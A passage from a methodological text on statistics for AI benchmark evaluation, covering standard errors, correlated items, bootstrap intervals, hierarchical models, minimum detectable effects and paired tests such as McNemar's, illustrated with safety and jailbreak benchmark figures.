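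Variation between training seeds can be larger or smaller than statistical noise, so an evaluator of training methods should estimate both. Some researchers use seed variation alone to measure all noise. Wang tested this practice with pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. On one question-answering benchmark, more of these pairs differed significantly than chance would produce, while on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fewer did.

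### Variance between items and within items

The two sources that affect every score, the items drawn and the random responses, fit into one formula. Let σ_b² be the variance between items, meaning the variance of each item's probability of a safe response. Let σ_w² be the variance within items, meaning the variance of repeated responses to one item, averaged over all items. With n independent items and K responses to each,

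SE = √( σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nK) )

For example, a system might behave safely 90% of the time on half of a benchmark's 200 items and 50% of the time on the other half, for an expected score of 70%. Each item's probability is 0.2 away from that average, so the variance between items, σ_b², is 0.04. The variance within items is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5, which is 0.17.

The two variances add up to 0.21, which equals 0.7 × 0.3. For pass-or-fail results the sum always equals p(1 − p), so with one response per item the new formula gives the same 3.2 points as the simple one. The simple standard error already includes the randomness of the responses, so adding a separate allowance for it counts it twice.

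| Responses per item | SE for the wider population of items | SE for these 200 items only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 points | 2.9 points |
| 5 | 1.9 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 1.7 points | 0.9 points |
| Unlimited | 1.4 points | 0 |

Collecting more responses per item can remove all uncertainty about how the system performs on these 200 items, but the standard error for its performance on similar items never falls below 1.4 points. Five responses to each of the 200 items give a standard error of 1.9 points, while one response to each of 1,000 different items would give 1.4.

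How much repeats help depends on how much of the variance is within prompts rather than between them. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1.0, the variance within prompts is at most 0.086 by Larsen's figures, roughly half of the total for a model that refuses 79% of requests. At temperature 0 the share is at most about a ninth, so even unlimited repeats would reduce the standard error by only 6%. Whether this model refuses seems to depend more on the prompt than on chance. In contrast, Wang found that response noise usually exceeded item noise on mathematics and programming tests, but that result concerns differences between two models rather than single scores.

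An evaluator needs at least two responses per item to estimate the two parts. The variance among the responses to each item, averaged over items, estimates σ_w². The variance of the item averages overestimates σ_b² because those averages still contain response noise, so the evaluator subtracts σ_w²/K from the variance of the averages.

A common shortcut is to run the whole benchmark several times and take the standard deviation of the total scores. This leaves out the variance between items and gives an imprecise estimate of the remaining response variance. In Wang's simulation of 100 items and five runs, the shortcut's estimates of the response variance had about 500 times the variance of estimates calculated item by item. The typical error was about 70% with the shortcut and 3% with the item-by-item calculation.

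### The bootstrap

These formulas apply to averages, but safety researchers also report metrics such as F1 or the geometric mean of headroom closed, for which the error formulas are awkward or unreliable. The bootstrap is a general method for such cases. For example, a computer draws 200 items at random from a 200-item benchmark, putting each back before the next draw, so some items appear several times and about 37% never appear. It calculates the metric on this sample, then repeats this thousands of times. The standard deviation of the results estimates the standard error, and the middle 95% of them form a confidence interval. The bootstrap offers no advantage for a plain average because it agrees with the formula.

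The method imitates drawing new items from the population by drawing from the observed items instead, so it cannot capture variation that the data lack. If all 200 responses are safe, every sample scores 100% and the interval has zero width, the same failure as with the simple formula. If all the responses come from one trained model, the interval excludes noise from the training seed, however many samples are drawn.

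The evaluator must also resample independent units. If a developer has written ten versions of each scenario, the computer should draw whole scenarios with all their versions, because drawing the versions separately would treat them as independent and make the interval too narrow.

### Related items and the effective sample size

The cost of related items follows from the variance of an average. If m results each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, their average has variance σ²(1 + (m − 1)r)/m. With r at zero this is the usual σ²/m, and with r at one it is σ², as if there were only one result. A benchmark of n items in groups of m therefore has the precision of a smaller number of independent items:

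effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

In the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark, for example, Maple and colleagues put each of 264 seed prompts through 11 attacks, which gives 2,904 responses per system. The 11 responses to one seed concern the same hazardous request, so they probably resemble one another. The next table shows the effective number of responses for several assumed correlations. It also gives the standard error for a system whose unsafe-response rate is 18.65%, the average for all systems under attack.

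| Assumed correlation r | Effective number of responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,904 | 0.7 points |
| 0.1 | 1,452 | 1.0 points |
| 0.5 | 484 | 1.8 points |
| 1 | 264 | 2.4 points |

At a correlation of 0.5, the formula for independent items gives an error bar less than half as wide as it should be. The problem is more serious within a single hazard category, where each system gives 264 responses to 24 seeds. At the same correlation, these are equivalent to 44 independent responses, with a standard error of 5.9 points.

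The value of 0.5 is an assumption, but published data show that correlations can be this high. In Qiu's experiment, described earlier, the variance of the score on 100 mathematics problems from 10 templates was about 7.3 times what it would be for independent items. That implies a correlation of about 0.7 and an effective sample size of 14. Attacks may change a request more than new numbers change a templated problem, so the correlation in the jailbreak data could well be lower.

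One can avoid estimating r by averaging the 11 results for each seed and calculating the standard error from the 264 averages. This treats the attacks as fixed. Anyone who wants to generalise to other attacks has a sample of only 11 attacks, and adding seeds would not make it larger.

Repeated responses to one item also form a group, with r equal to σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²). In the 200-item example, r is 0.04/0.21, or 0.19. The 1,000 responses, five per item, are then equivalent to 568 independent ones, which gives the same standard error as before, 1.9 points.

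### Accuracy on these items and accuracy in general

Evaluators often report a standard error without saying whether it refers to the items in the test or to a wider population of items. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) give the two quantities separate names in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Benchmark accuracy is a system's expected performance on the fixed items of a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its expected performance on all potential items similar to them.

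Only the variance within items counts for benchmark accuracy, as in the last column of the 200-item table. The usual standard error also includes the variance between items, so it is too large for benchmark accuracy, according to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication. It is valid for generalized accuracy, where both variances count. Two systems can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, and NIST's results include such pairs.

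Keller and colleagues also propose estimating accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, this is the logistic curve used earlier to examine ceilings, with an ability θ for each system j and a separate easiness b for each item i:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = θ_j + b_i

Here p is the probability that system j succeeds on item i. The model treats the values of b as random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and estimates the spread of that distribution along with the abilities. Benchmark accuracy is the average of the fitted probabilities over the actual items, and generalized accuracy is the average over the whole normal distribution.

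The second average, generalized accuracy, differs from the probability of success on a typical item. If a system has an ability of 1 and item easiness has a standard deviation of 2, the system succeeds on an item of average difficulty 73% of the time. Its generalized accuracy is only about 65%, because very hard items lower the average more than very easy items raise it.

The researchers applied the method to 22 frontier models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages). All the methods they compared gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy. The simple average gave the widest confidence intervals, a method that used several responses per question gave narrower ones, and the mixed model gave the narrowest. NIST illustrates this comparison with GPQA Diamond.

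The statistical model also separates the two variances. A set of models scored about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with questions about small tables and one about logical fallacies. The models answered each table question more consistently, but their performance varied more from question to question on that task. Repeated responses would therefore improve the estimate more for the fallacies, a difference that the average scores don't show.

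The mixed model gains its extra precision from extra assumptions, and NIST claims the advantage only for models that fit the data well. Safety benchmarks can break the assumptions in several ways:

- The items may fall into two clumps, one that every system handles safely and one that every system fails, which a normal distribution describes poorly.
- Items from one template share a difficulty, so the model needs a further term for the template.
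- Two systems may have different weak spots, as systems A and C did in the screening example, whereas the simplest model puts the items in the same order of difficulty for every system.
- If developers screened the items, the wider population consists of items that would have passed the same screen, and the result says little about ordinary requests.

Some of these problems are visible in the fitted model. For GPQA Diamond, NIST found that the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels, which may mean that people and models find different questions hard or that the labels are wrong. But checking the fit cannot settle the choice of population.

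### Hierarchical models for small samples

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), developed at the UK AI Security Institute, is a Bayesian version of the same approach. It arranges evaluation data in levels, with responses grouped within items, items within subdomains and subdomains within domains. The analyst first states which parameter values are plausible (the prior), and the software combines this with the data. The paper recommends the method particularly for expensive tests of AI agents, where an evaluation may have fewer than 20 data points.

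The main benefit for small samples is partial pooling, which moves the estimate for a small group towards the average of all groups. Suppose that hazard categories average 80% safe responses with a true standard deviation of 10 points, and that one category of 10 items scores 40%. The standard error of that score is about 13 points, which is larger than the real variation between categories. Partial pooling therefore gives the overall average more weight than the category's own score, and the estimate is about 65%. This is usually closer to the truth than the raw score, but it can also hide a category that is exceptionally unsafe.

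In their first example, Luettgau and colleagues measured Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. Their model estimated its accuracy at 47% for coding (95% interval 44 to 49) and 84% for reasoning (83 to 85). Conventional 95% intervals would be almost the same, at about 44 to 50 and 83 to 85, so with this many items the simpler method does just as well for each domain. The researchers say that conventional standard errors were much narrower than their intervals and could produce overconfidence, but they compared a single standard error with a 95% interval. The two methods differ more on the overall score. Their model places it midway between the domains, at about 65%, while a plain average over items gives about 78% because there are far more reasoning items.

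With little data, the prior can decide the result. In this example the prior assumed that domains differ very little, with a standard deviation of around 0.1 on the model's logarithmic scale, and the thousands of items easily outweighed it. With 20 items in each domain, the same prior would reduce the 37-point gap between coding and reasoning to a few points. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking in advance what results a prior implies, which is essential for a small safety test. *evalstats*, a statistics package for AI evaluation, uses conventional methods instead, although its documentation, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), acknowledges that Bayesian methods are more principled in small studies.

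*HiBayES*, by Luettgau and colleagues, includes a decision rule that needs more caution. It treats two systems as equivalent if one system's interval lies entirely inside the other's. Suppose one system scores 80% on 2,000 items, with an interval of 78 to 82, and another scores 75% on 20 items, with an interval of roughly 53 to 89. They would count as equivalent under this rule, although the second could be 25 points worse. A developer who wanted to show that a fix had done no damage could pass this test more easily by collecting less data.

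### A noise rule based on five repeats

Many teams use a simpler procedure, in which they run each version of a system a few times and accept a difference only if it exceeds the spread of the repeats. Grynets and colleagues use a strict form of this rule, in which the difference between two averages must exceed the sum of the two ranges (highest score minus lowest). They rejected an apparent gain of 18.7 points because the two ranges summed to 20.3.

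They then simulated the rule with normally distributed scores and compared it with Welch's test, a standard test for the difference between two averages. The table shows how large a true difference has to be for each method to detect it 80% of the time. Here, σ is the standard deviation of a single run.

| Runs per system | Range rule | Welch's test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.65σ | 3.51σ |
| 5 | 5.78σ | 2.09σ |
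| 10 | 7.17σ | 1.32σ |

The range rule almost never raises a false alarm (below 0.01% at five runs), but it becomes less sensitive as the evaluator adds runs. More runs bring more extreme scores, so the range grows while the standard error shrinks. On the 200-item benchmark above, a single run has a σ of 2.9 points for fixed items. With five runs per system, the range rule would need a true difference of about 17 points, and Welch's test about 6.

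The simulation also shows how often an experiment with five runs per system and an exact replication would disagree about which system is better. They would disagree 33.7% of the time if the true difference is 0.5σ, 10.6% at 1σ, and 0.16% at 2σ. On the 200-item benchmark, 0.5σ is about 1.5 points, so about a third of replications would reverse the sign of a gain that size. In the researchers' own data, one effect went from +23.3 points to −9.3 between nominally identical repetitions.

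The simulation assumes that scores are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, but real evaluations depart from these assumptions. Shared prompts or stored responses can make repeats too similar, and scores near the end of the scale are not normally distributed. A more basic limitation is that repeats on fixed items don't show how much results vary with the choice of items, so a result could reverse on a new benchmark of the same kind more often than these figures suggest.

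The rule is weakest when a system always gives the same answers. Two models in the intent-classification test had no variation across five repeats. For one of them, the rewritten descriptions lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, which is little more than one case on a test of about 40. If that model also had no variation under the new wording, the combined range would be zero and the rule would count any difference as an effect.

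## How many items are needed to detect a given gap

The difference between two systems' scores is noisier than either score alone, because both scores contribute random error. The calculation is simplest when each system answers its own random draw of items. Bowyer and colleagues point out that the same calculation applies when an evaluator has only the overall scores and cannot match the two systems' responses item by item.

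### The minimum detectable effect for separate samples

The errors in the two scores are independent, so their variances add. If the true scores are p₁ and p₂ and each system answers n items,

SE of the difference = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

When both scores are close to a common value p, this becomes √(2p(1 − p)/n), or 1.41 times the standard error of a single score. The MDE is then

MDE = 2.80 × √( 2p(1 − p)/n )

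The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. If two systems each score about 50% on 200 items, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 5 points, so an observed difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 × 5 = 9.8 points. Observed differences scatter around the true one in a bell curve, and 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. For 80% of observed differences to exceed 9.8 points, the true difference must therefore be 0.84 × 5 = 4.2 points above 9.8, or 14.0 points.

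An observed difference of 11 points would be significant here even though it is smaller than the MDE. The MDE is used to plan a study, not to judge whether its results are significant. MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* addresses this common confusion.

The multiplier also depends on whether the test looks for a change in one direction (one-sided) or both (two-sided). Bloom (1995), writing about experiments on social programmes, illustrated the MDE with a one-sided test, which lowers the 1.96 to 1.64 and the multiplier to about 2.49. A developer who used a one-sided test to look for improvements would not be testing for harm.

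The table applies the two-sided formula at p = 0.5, where the noise is greatest. All differences are in percentage points.

| Items per system | SE of the difference | Smallest significant difference | MDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14.1 | 27.7 | 39.6 |
| 50 | 10.0 | 19.6 | 28.0 |
| 100 | 7.1 | 13.9 | 19.8 |
| 200 | 5.0 | 9.8 | 14.0 |
| 500 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
| 5,000 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

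*Back-of-the-envelope power calcs*, a World Bank blog post on Development Impact, gives the MDE for two samples of any size as 2.8σ√(1/N_C + 1/N_T), where N_C and N_T are the sample sizes and σ is the standard deviation of one result. For pass-or-fail items, σ is √(p(1 − p)). If a new system answers 25 items, the MDE at p = 0.5 is at least 28 points, however many items the baseline uses.

Solving the formula for n gives the sample size needed to detect a chosen difference d:

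n = 7.85 × ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) / d²

Here 7.85 is the square of 2.80, calculated before rounding. For scores near 50%, detecting a difference of 20 points takes about 100 items per system, 10 points about 390, 5 points about 1,570 and 1 point about 39,000.

### What 25 samples can show

Chen and colleagues claim that 25 items are enough to tell a real gain from noise. As a test of that claim, the next table shows how likely a real gain is to be statistically significant when a model has a baseline of 50% and answers different items before and after training.

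| True gain | 25 items | 200 items |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 6% | 17% |
| 10 points | 11% | 52% |
| 20 points | 31% | 99% |
| 30 points | 65% | over 99% |
| 40 points | 93% | over 99% |

With 25 items, a safety fix has to raise the score from 50% to about 85% to have an 80% chance of being detected. That would be a very large gain for a safety fix. It is 35 points, a little below the 40 in the earlier table, because a score of 85% has less noise than one of 50%. Smaller gains sometimes reach significance by luck, but the observed gain is then misleading. If the true gain is 10 points, a significant result will usually show a gain of more than 20.

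Detection is less reliable near the ceiling of 0.9. Suppose a model with a baseline just under 90% becomes perfectly safe after training. With 25 items before and after, the usual test finds a significant difference only if the untrained model failed at least four times, which happens about 24% of the time. A benchmark can therefore satisfy all three numerical conditions and still miss a perfect fix about three times out of four. Fisher's exact test, a stricter alternative for small samples, would require at least six failures and detect the fix about 3% of the time.

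Two features of the study make this less serious than it sounds. The average benchmark had around 200 examples, so its MDE at a baseline of 50% was closer to 14 points than 40. Chen and colleagues also tested each model on the same benchmark before and after training, which allows a paired comparison of the responses, item by item, that can detect smaller changes.

Their rule for templates counts scenarios instead of versions, which also makes the minimum stricter than it looks. Under this rule, 25 scenarios with ten versions each count as 25 items. At the high correlation that Qiu found between mathematics problems from one template, those 250 versions would be equivalent to about 33 independent items, so the rule is roughly right. It would be too strict for loosely related items. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks from 12 code repositories, the correlation between tasks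 from the same repository was about 0.04. At that value, 250 items in groups of ten would be equivalent to nearly 190 independent ones.

Chen and colleagues also gain precision by using several benchmarks for each kind of misbehaviour. With a simple average, three benchmarks of 25 items would have an MDE of about 23 points, and three of 200 items about 8 points. The study uses a geometric mean, which behaves differently, but agreement across benchmarks is still evidence that one small test cannot provide. The leading method for each of the ten kinds of misbehaviour also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the AI agents had never seen. Chance alone would very rarely produce ten wins out of ten. The finding that training helped is therefore much better supported than a small gain on any one benchmark.

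These points support the study more than they support the 25-item minimum. An average of 200 items does not help a benchmark that has only 25, which is the kind of benchmark the minimum is for. No other fixed minimum would solve the problem, because the number of items needed depends on the baseline and the size of the improvement. The table shows how many items per system are needed to detect a fix that closes 20% of the headroom.

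| Baseline | Score after the fix | Items needed per system |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 50 |
| 50% | 60% | 385 |
| 70% | 76% | 856 |
| 90% | 92% | 3,210 |

Across the range of baselines that Chen and colleagues allow, the number of items needed to detect the same proportional improvement varies by a factor of more than 60. A minimum item count alone therefore can't show whether a benchmark can detect a given gap. It usefully excludes some benchmarks that are far too small, but an evaluator also needs a baseline and a target difference to tell whether the rest are large enough.

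### Intervals for small samples

The formulas above rely on the bell curve, which is a poor approximation for small samples and extreme scores. The usual interval's width depends on the observed score, so the interval becomes narrow when chance has raised the score furthest above its true value. In the extreme case, a perfect score, the width shrinks to zero.

Suppose a system behaves safely 95% of the time and answers 25 items. It has a 28% chance of answering all 25 safely, in which case the usual 95% confidence interval misses the true rate. Across all possible results, that interval contains the true rate only 72% of the time.

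The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each possible true score rather than from the observed score. It includes every true score for which the observed result lies within 1.96 standard errors. After 25 safe responses out of 25, the interval includes a true score of 90%, because the observed 100% is only 1.7 standard errors away, but excludes 85%, which is 2.1 standard errors away. In the example with a true score of 95%, the Wilson interval contains the true score 97% of the time.

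A simple Bayesian interval starts by treating every true score from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After s safe responses to n items, the plausible scores follow a beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and n − s + 1, and the interval covers the middle 95% of it. To the nearest percentage point, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals agree in all three of these cases:

| Safe responses out of 25 | Usual interval | Wilson or Bayesian interval |
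|---|---|---|
| 13 | 32% to 72% | 33% to 70% |
| 23 | 81% to 103% | 75% to 98% |
| 25 | 100% to 100% | 87% to 100% |

The choice of interval method hardly matters for scores in the middle of the scale. Near either end, the usual interval can include impossible values. Bootstrap intervals also contained the true value too rarely in small-sample simulations by Bowyer and colleagues.

Whether a difference between two systems counts as significant can depend on the statistical method. Suppose one system gives 21 safe responses out of 25 and the other gives 25 out of 25. The usual interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 30 points, which counts as significant, but it treats the perfect score as having no sampling error. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.11, well short of significance. This test guarantees a false alarm rate of no more than 5%, but it misses more real differences.

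Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian calculation for such cases. It draws many plausible scores for each system from the two beta distributions and subtracts one system's scores from the other's. Here the middle 95% of the differences runs from just below zero to about 32 points, and the probability that the second system is safer is 97.5%. Developers often want to know that probability, but it depends on the assumption that all scores were equally plausible before testing. When the researchers simulated evaluations in which this assumption was wrong, the Bayesian intervals generally did at least as well as the usual ones.

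Their paper's title warns against using the usual method with fewer than "a few hundred" data points, but they deliberately give no exact cut-off because the sample size needed depends on the circumstances. A benchmark with 25 items is easily small enough for the method to be risky. A better interval represents the uncertainty more accurately but doesn't reduce it much, as the range from 33% to 70% shows.

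### Setting the size in advance

Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) used the results of nine language models to calculate a minimum detectable effect (MDE) for each of the 35 medical benchmarks in MedHELM. For each pair of models, they divided the standard deviation of the item-by-item score differences by the square root of the number of items and multiplied by 2.80. They then averaged over the pairs. This formula is for paired comparisons, so it generally gives smaller MDEs than the formula for separate samples.

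The published MDEs range from 0.7 points for MedDialog, which asks for summaries of conversations between doctors and patients, to 9.2 points for RaceBias, which asks models to recognise racially biased answers to medical questions. The median is 3.3 points, and ten of the 35 benchmarks have an MDE of at least 5 points. Anyone testing a tenth model can look up whether a benchmark can detect the difference they care about. If it can't, they can use the formula to calculate how much larger the benchmark would have to be. For example, halving the MDE of RaceBias to 4.6 points would require about four times as many items.

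A low MDE does not by itself make a benchmark better at separating models. Many of the smallest MDEs are for free-text tasks, which a jury of language models scores on a graded scale. These scores may vary little from item to item, but the differences between models may also be small. Bedi and colleagues say their table supports the claim that the differences they found between models are significant. It can do so only if readers compare each difference with that benchmark's MDE, since the MDE does not depend on how far apart the models scored.

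Earlier results can also show how much more scores vary when items come from fewer sources. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu used ten randomly chosen public submissions to predict this increase for 119 others. When tasks came from two or more repositories, the prediction was within 3% of the typical result. Forty tasks drawn at random gave a standard deviation of 7.1 points, and forty from only two repositories gave 9.0. For two systems tested on separately drawn sets, that would raise the MDE from about 28 to 36 points. Individual submissions varied a good deal around the typical value, so this method is better for planning than for calculating a final error bar.

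Simulation is an alternative when a benchmark's developers can generate more items than they can practically run. Sourada, Vendrame and Hajič (2026), in *Music I Care About*, generated multiple-choice questions about recordings and scores of ten chorales. The full set would have had 12,666 items. They drew ten random subsets at each of six sizes and measured the accuracy of several models on them. For each pair of models, they shifted one model's ten results so that the average gap was the size they wanted to test, then ran a t-test on the two sets of ten. They defined the detectable effect as the smallest gap at which every pair differed significantly after correcting for the number of comparisons.

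The last column of this table gives the MDE from the formula for separate samples, assuming p = 0.5 and one run per model.

| Questions | Detectable gap in the simulation | MDE from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 30 points | 51 points |
| 75 | 12 points | 23 points |
| 150 | 8 points | 16 points |
| 300 | 6 points | 11 points |
| 750 | 3 points | 7 points |
| 1,500 | 2 points | 5 points |

The simulated figures are smaller mainly because each t-test used ten subsets per model, which is roughly ten times as much data as the stated number of questions would provide. Fixing the average gap also removed the chance variation that makes a real difference look smaller in some runs. The figures are therefore not the gaps that a single run would detect 80% of the time.

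Sourada and colleagues chose 300 questions to detect gaps of 6 points and ran eight models once each. If each model had answered a separate sample of that size once, a true gap of 6 points would be significant only about a third of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.0%, far enough ahead of the next model's 46.3% to leave little doubt that the difference is real. The other seven models scored between 39.3% and 46.3%, and even the largest gap among them would not be significant by the formula for separate samples. Comparing the models question by question might separate some of them. However, the 300 items were 100 questions, each asked about a recording, a picture of the musical score and a text version of the score, so they were not 300 independent tests.

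With a small change, the simulation can estimate the smallest gap that a given number of items can reliably detect. In each trial, the evaluator would draw a set of that many items, simulate responses from two systems with a known gap between them, and run the intended test. After a thousand trials, the share of significant results is the power, and the evaluator can increase the gap until that share reaches 80%. This also works for metrics and designs that have no convenient formula.

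### A limit on any method of analysis

A more sophisticated analysis can sometimes get more out of the same data, but there is a limit. Hait (2026), in *When Is a Relevance Threshold Statistically Resolvable?*, considers a researcher who has chosen the smallest effect that matters, Δ, and wants to tell effects that matter from those that do not. The central quantity is Δ measured in standard errors. For a score on pass-or-fail items it is

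λ = Δ / √( p(1 − p)/n )

Hait judges a method by the sum of two worst-case error rates, one for calling a negligible effect important and one for calling an important effect negligible. A method that ignores the data and always gives the same answer has a sum of 1. Under the theorem, if Δ becomes small relative to 1/√n, the best achievable sum approaches 1, so no test, interval or Bayesian model can do appreciably better than ignoring the data. If Δ shrinks exactly in step with 1/√n, some errors always remain. If it shrinks more slowly or stays fixed, enough items can make the errors as rare as one likes.

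Hait also gives an exact formula for normally distributed errors, which applies approximately to the difference between two benchmark scores. Suppose the smallest difference that matters is 5 points, and an evaluator wants only to distinguish differences of up to 2.5 points from differences of at least 7.5 points, in either direction. With scores near 50% and separate samples, the lowest possible sum of the error rates is 0.94 with 25 items per system, 0.66 with 200, 0.26 with 1,000 and 0.01 with 5,000. A benchmark of 25 items therefore gives almost no information about whether a difference in this range is large enough to matter, however the evaluator analyzes the results.

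The theorem assumes independent observations, a single quantity of interest and a threshold chosen before seeing the data. It limits what an analysis can extract from a given kind of data. An evaluator who cannot add more items may therefore still be able to detect smaller gaps by collecting different data, for instance by giving both systems the same items.

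## Comparing systems on the same items and with repeated responses

When two systems answer the same items, part of the noise in their scores cancels. A benchmark that happens to contain many hard prompts lowers both scores but has much less effect on the difference between them. If the systems answer separate samples, one may get harder prompts by chance, and readers can't tell this from the two overall scores.

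In a paired comparison, the evaluator subtracts one system's result from the other's on each item and averages these differences. The standard error is

SE of the difference = √( (V_A + V_B − 2C) / n )

V_A and V_B are the variances of the two systems' results across items, and C is their covariance, which is positive if the systems tend to succeed and fail on the same items. With separate samples, C is zero. If the variances are equal and the results have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference, as doubling the number of items would. Miller recommends pairing whenever practical, because the same questions tend to be hard even for unrelated models.

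### How often the systems disagree

For pass-or-fail items the calculation needs only two numbers. The difference on an item is 0 if the systems agree, and +1 or −1 if only one of them succeeds. Let d be the share of items on which they disagree and δ the difference between their scores. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, show that the variance of the difference on one item is d − δ². For small differences this is close to d, so

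MDE = 2.80 × √( d/n )

The table applies this to a benchmark of 200 items. Differences are in percentage points.

| Disagreement d | Smallest significant difference | MDE | Items needed to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 314 |
| 0.2 | 6.2 | 8.9 | 628 |
| 0.3 | 7.6 | 10.8 | 942 |
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 14.0 | 1,570 |

The last row matches the result for separate samples at a score of 50%, because two unrelated systems that each succeed half the time disagree on half the items. Suppose a fix raises a score from 50% to 60% on 200 items. With separate samples, the chance of detecting this gain was 52%. With the same items, detection is almost certain if the fix turns 10% of items from unsafe to safe and changes nothing else. If the fix improves 20% of items and worsens 10%, the gain is the same but the chance of detecting it is about 74%.

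Kübler and colleagues used paired tests to check whether more efficient ways of running a model reduce its accuracy. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell by 0.79 points over 25,282 items when some of its intermediate results were stored at lower precision. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of about 0.44 points for the difference, so the loss could be noise. But the two versions disagreed on only 9% of items, so the paired standard error was 0.19 points, less than a quarter of the loss.

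A high rate of disagreement doesn't show that a model has got worse. Another compressed version of the same model disagreed with the original on 8.7% of items but scored slightly higher. The harm depends on whether more items change for the worse than for the better.

To plan a test, an evaluator has to estimate d, and running the same system twice gives a rough minimum for it. Kübler and colleagues found that repeating a run, or changing the hardware or serving software, changed the result on 1.3% to 2.8% of items. The rate can be much higher at temperature 1.0. Larsen's data, described earlier, imply that two runs of Llama 3.1 8B would disagree on up to 17% of harmful prompts.

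Retraining adds more disagreement. For *PolyRoute*, a benchmark for sorting customer-support messages in 12 languages, Khan and K S (2026) trained their best system with three seeds, and any two versions gave different answers on 2.7% of the 322 items. They also published the benchmark's MDE at a stricter 1% significance level, which raises the multiplier from 2.80 to 3.42. The five best fine-tuned systems disagreed on 3.6% of items on average, which gives an MDE of 3.6 points. The largest gap among the five was 2.8 points, so the benchmark cannot reliably rank them.

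### McNemar's exact test and the smallest gap that can count

The formula above relies on a bell-curve approximation, which is unreliable when the systems disagree on few items. McNemar's exact test avoids this by treating each disagreement as a coin toss, which is fair if the systems are equally good. The evaluator discards the items on which the systems agree and counts how many of the rest each system got right. The p-value is twice the probability that a fair coin would give a split at least as lopsided in the observed direction.

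Suppose two systems disagree on 20 of 200 items. A split of 15 to 5 is significant (p = 0.041), but 14 to 6 is not (p = 0.115). The winner therefore needs a net lead of 10 items, or 5 percentage points. With 60 disagreements, it needs a split of 39 to 21, or a lead of 9 points. The items on which the systems agree affect the size of the lead in points but provide no evidence about which system is better. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) compares two ways for a chatbot to recall past conversations. The systems agreed on 1,473 of 1,985 questions, so only the other 512 provided evidence about which was better.

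That study reports that, at a disagreement rate of 0.25, the smallest statistically significant lead is 9.4 points on 108 questions, 5.5 on 322 and 2.2 on all 1,985. For an 80% chance of detecting a lead, the true lead would have to be about 13.5, 7.8 and 3.1 points, respectively.

The exact test also limits how small a significant gap between two systems can be. If they disagree on five items and one system wins all five, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. If it wins six of six, p is 0.031. Significance at the 5% level therefore requires at least six disagreements and a gap of at least 6/n, where n is the number of items. A one-sided test needs only five disagreements.

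Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, calculated this floor for seven benchmarks of AI agents. They also used simulations based on the observed disagreements to estimate the gap needed for 80% power. Both values are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Floor (6/n) | Gap for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 33 | 18.2 | 22.8 |
| CORE-Bench | 45 | 13.3 | 24.9 |
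| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 48 | 12.5 | 20.7 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | 12.0 | 30.2 |
| SciCode | 65 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| GAIA | 165 | 3.6 | 13.3 |
| USACO | 307 | 2.0 | 6.6 |

On AssistantBench, the best and worst agents were 15.2 points apart, less than the floor of 18.2, so no two agents could differ significantly. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of software repair tasks, the leading agent cost $170.78 to run and a cheaper one cost $34.16. The leader was ahead by 14.6 points, or a net seven tasks, which is above the floor. But if the cheaper agent solved even two tasks that the leader missed, the leader would have solved nine that the cheaper agent missed, and p would be 0.065. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Srinivasan and Menzies could not distinguish the two agents, though they stress that this doesn't make them equivalent.

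Because of this floor, two of the admission rules that Chen and colleagues used can conflict. On a benchmark with their minimum of 25 items, a gain must be at least 24 points to be significant in this test. Their ceiling, however, allows baselines just under 0.9, which leave little more than 10 points of room for improvement. For example, a benchmark on which a model behaves safely on 22 of 25 items satisfies every numerical rule, but even a perfect fix would change only three results and give p = 0.25, which is not significant.

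This suggests checking that the untrained model fails at least six items, which accounts for both the baseline and the number of items. At a true baseline of 0.9, a benchmark needs about 80 items for an 80% chance of passing this check. Even then, only a perfect or nearly perfect fix would reach significance.

### What several responses per item add

The 6/n floor applies when each system gives one pass-or-fail response per item. If each system answers every item several times, the evaluator can compare the average results, which vary less by chance. The MDE for K responses per item from each system is

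MDE = 2.80 × √( (ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/K) / n )

σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances within items for the two systems, as defined earlier. ω² is the variance, across items, of the true difference between them. It is zero if one system is better by the same amount on every item, and large if each has its own strengths. Repeated responses reduce only the second part, so the gain stops once (σ_A² + σ_B²)/K is small compared with ω².

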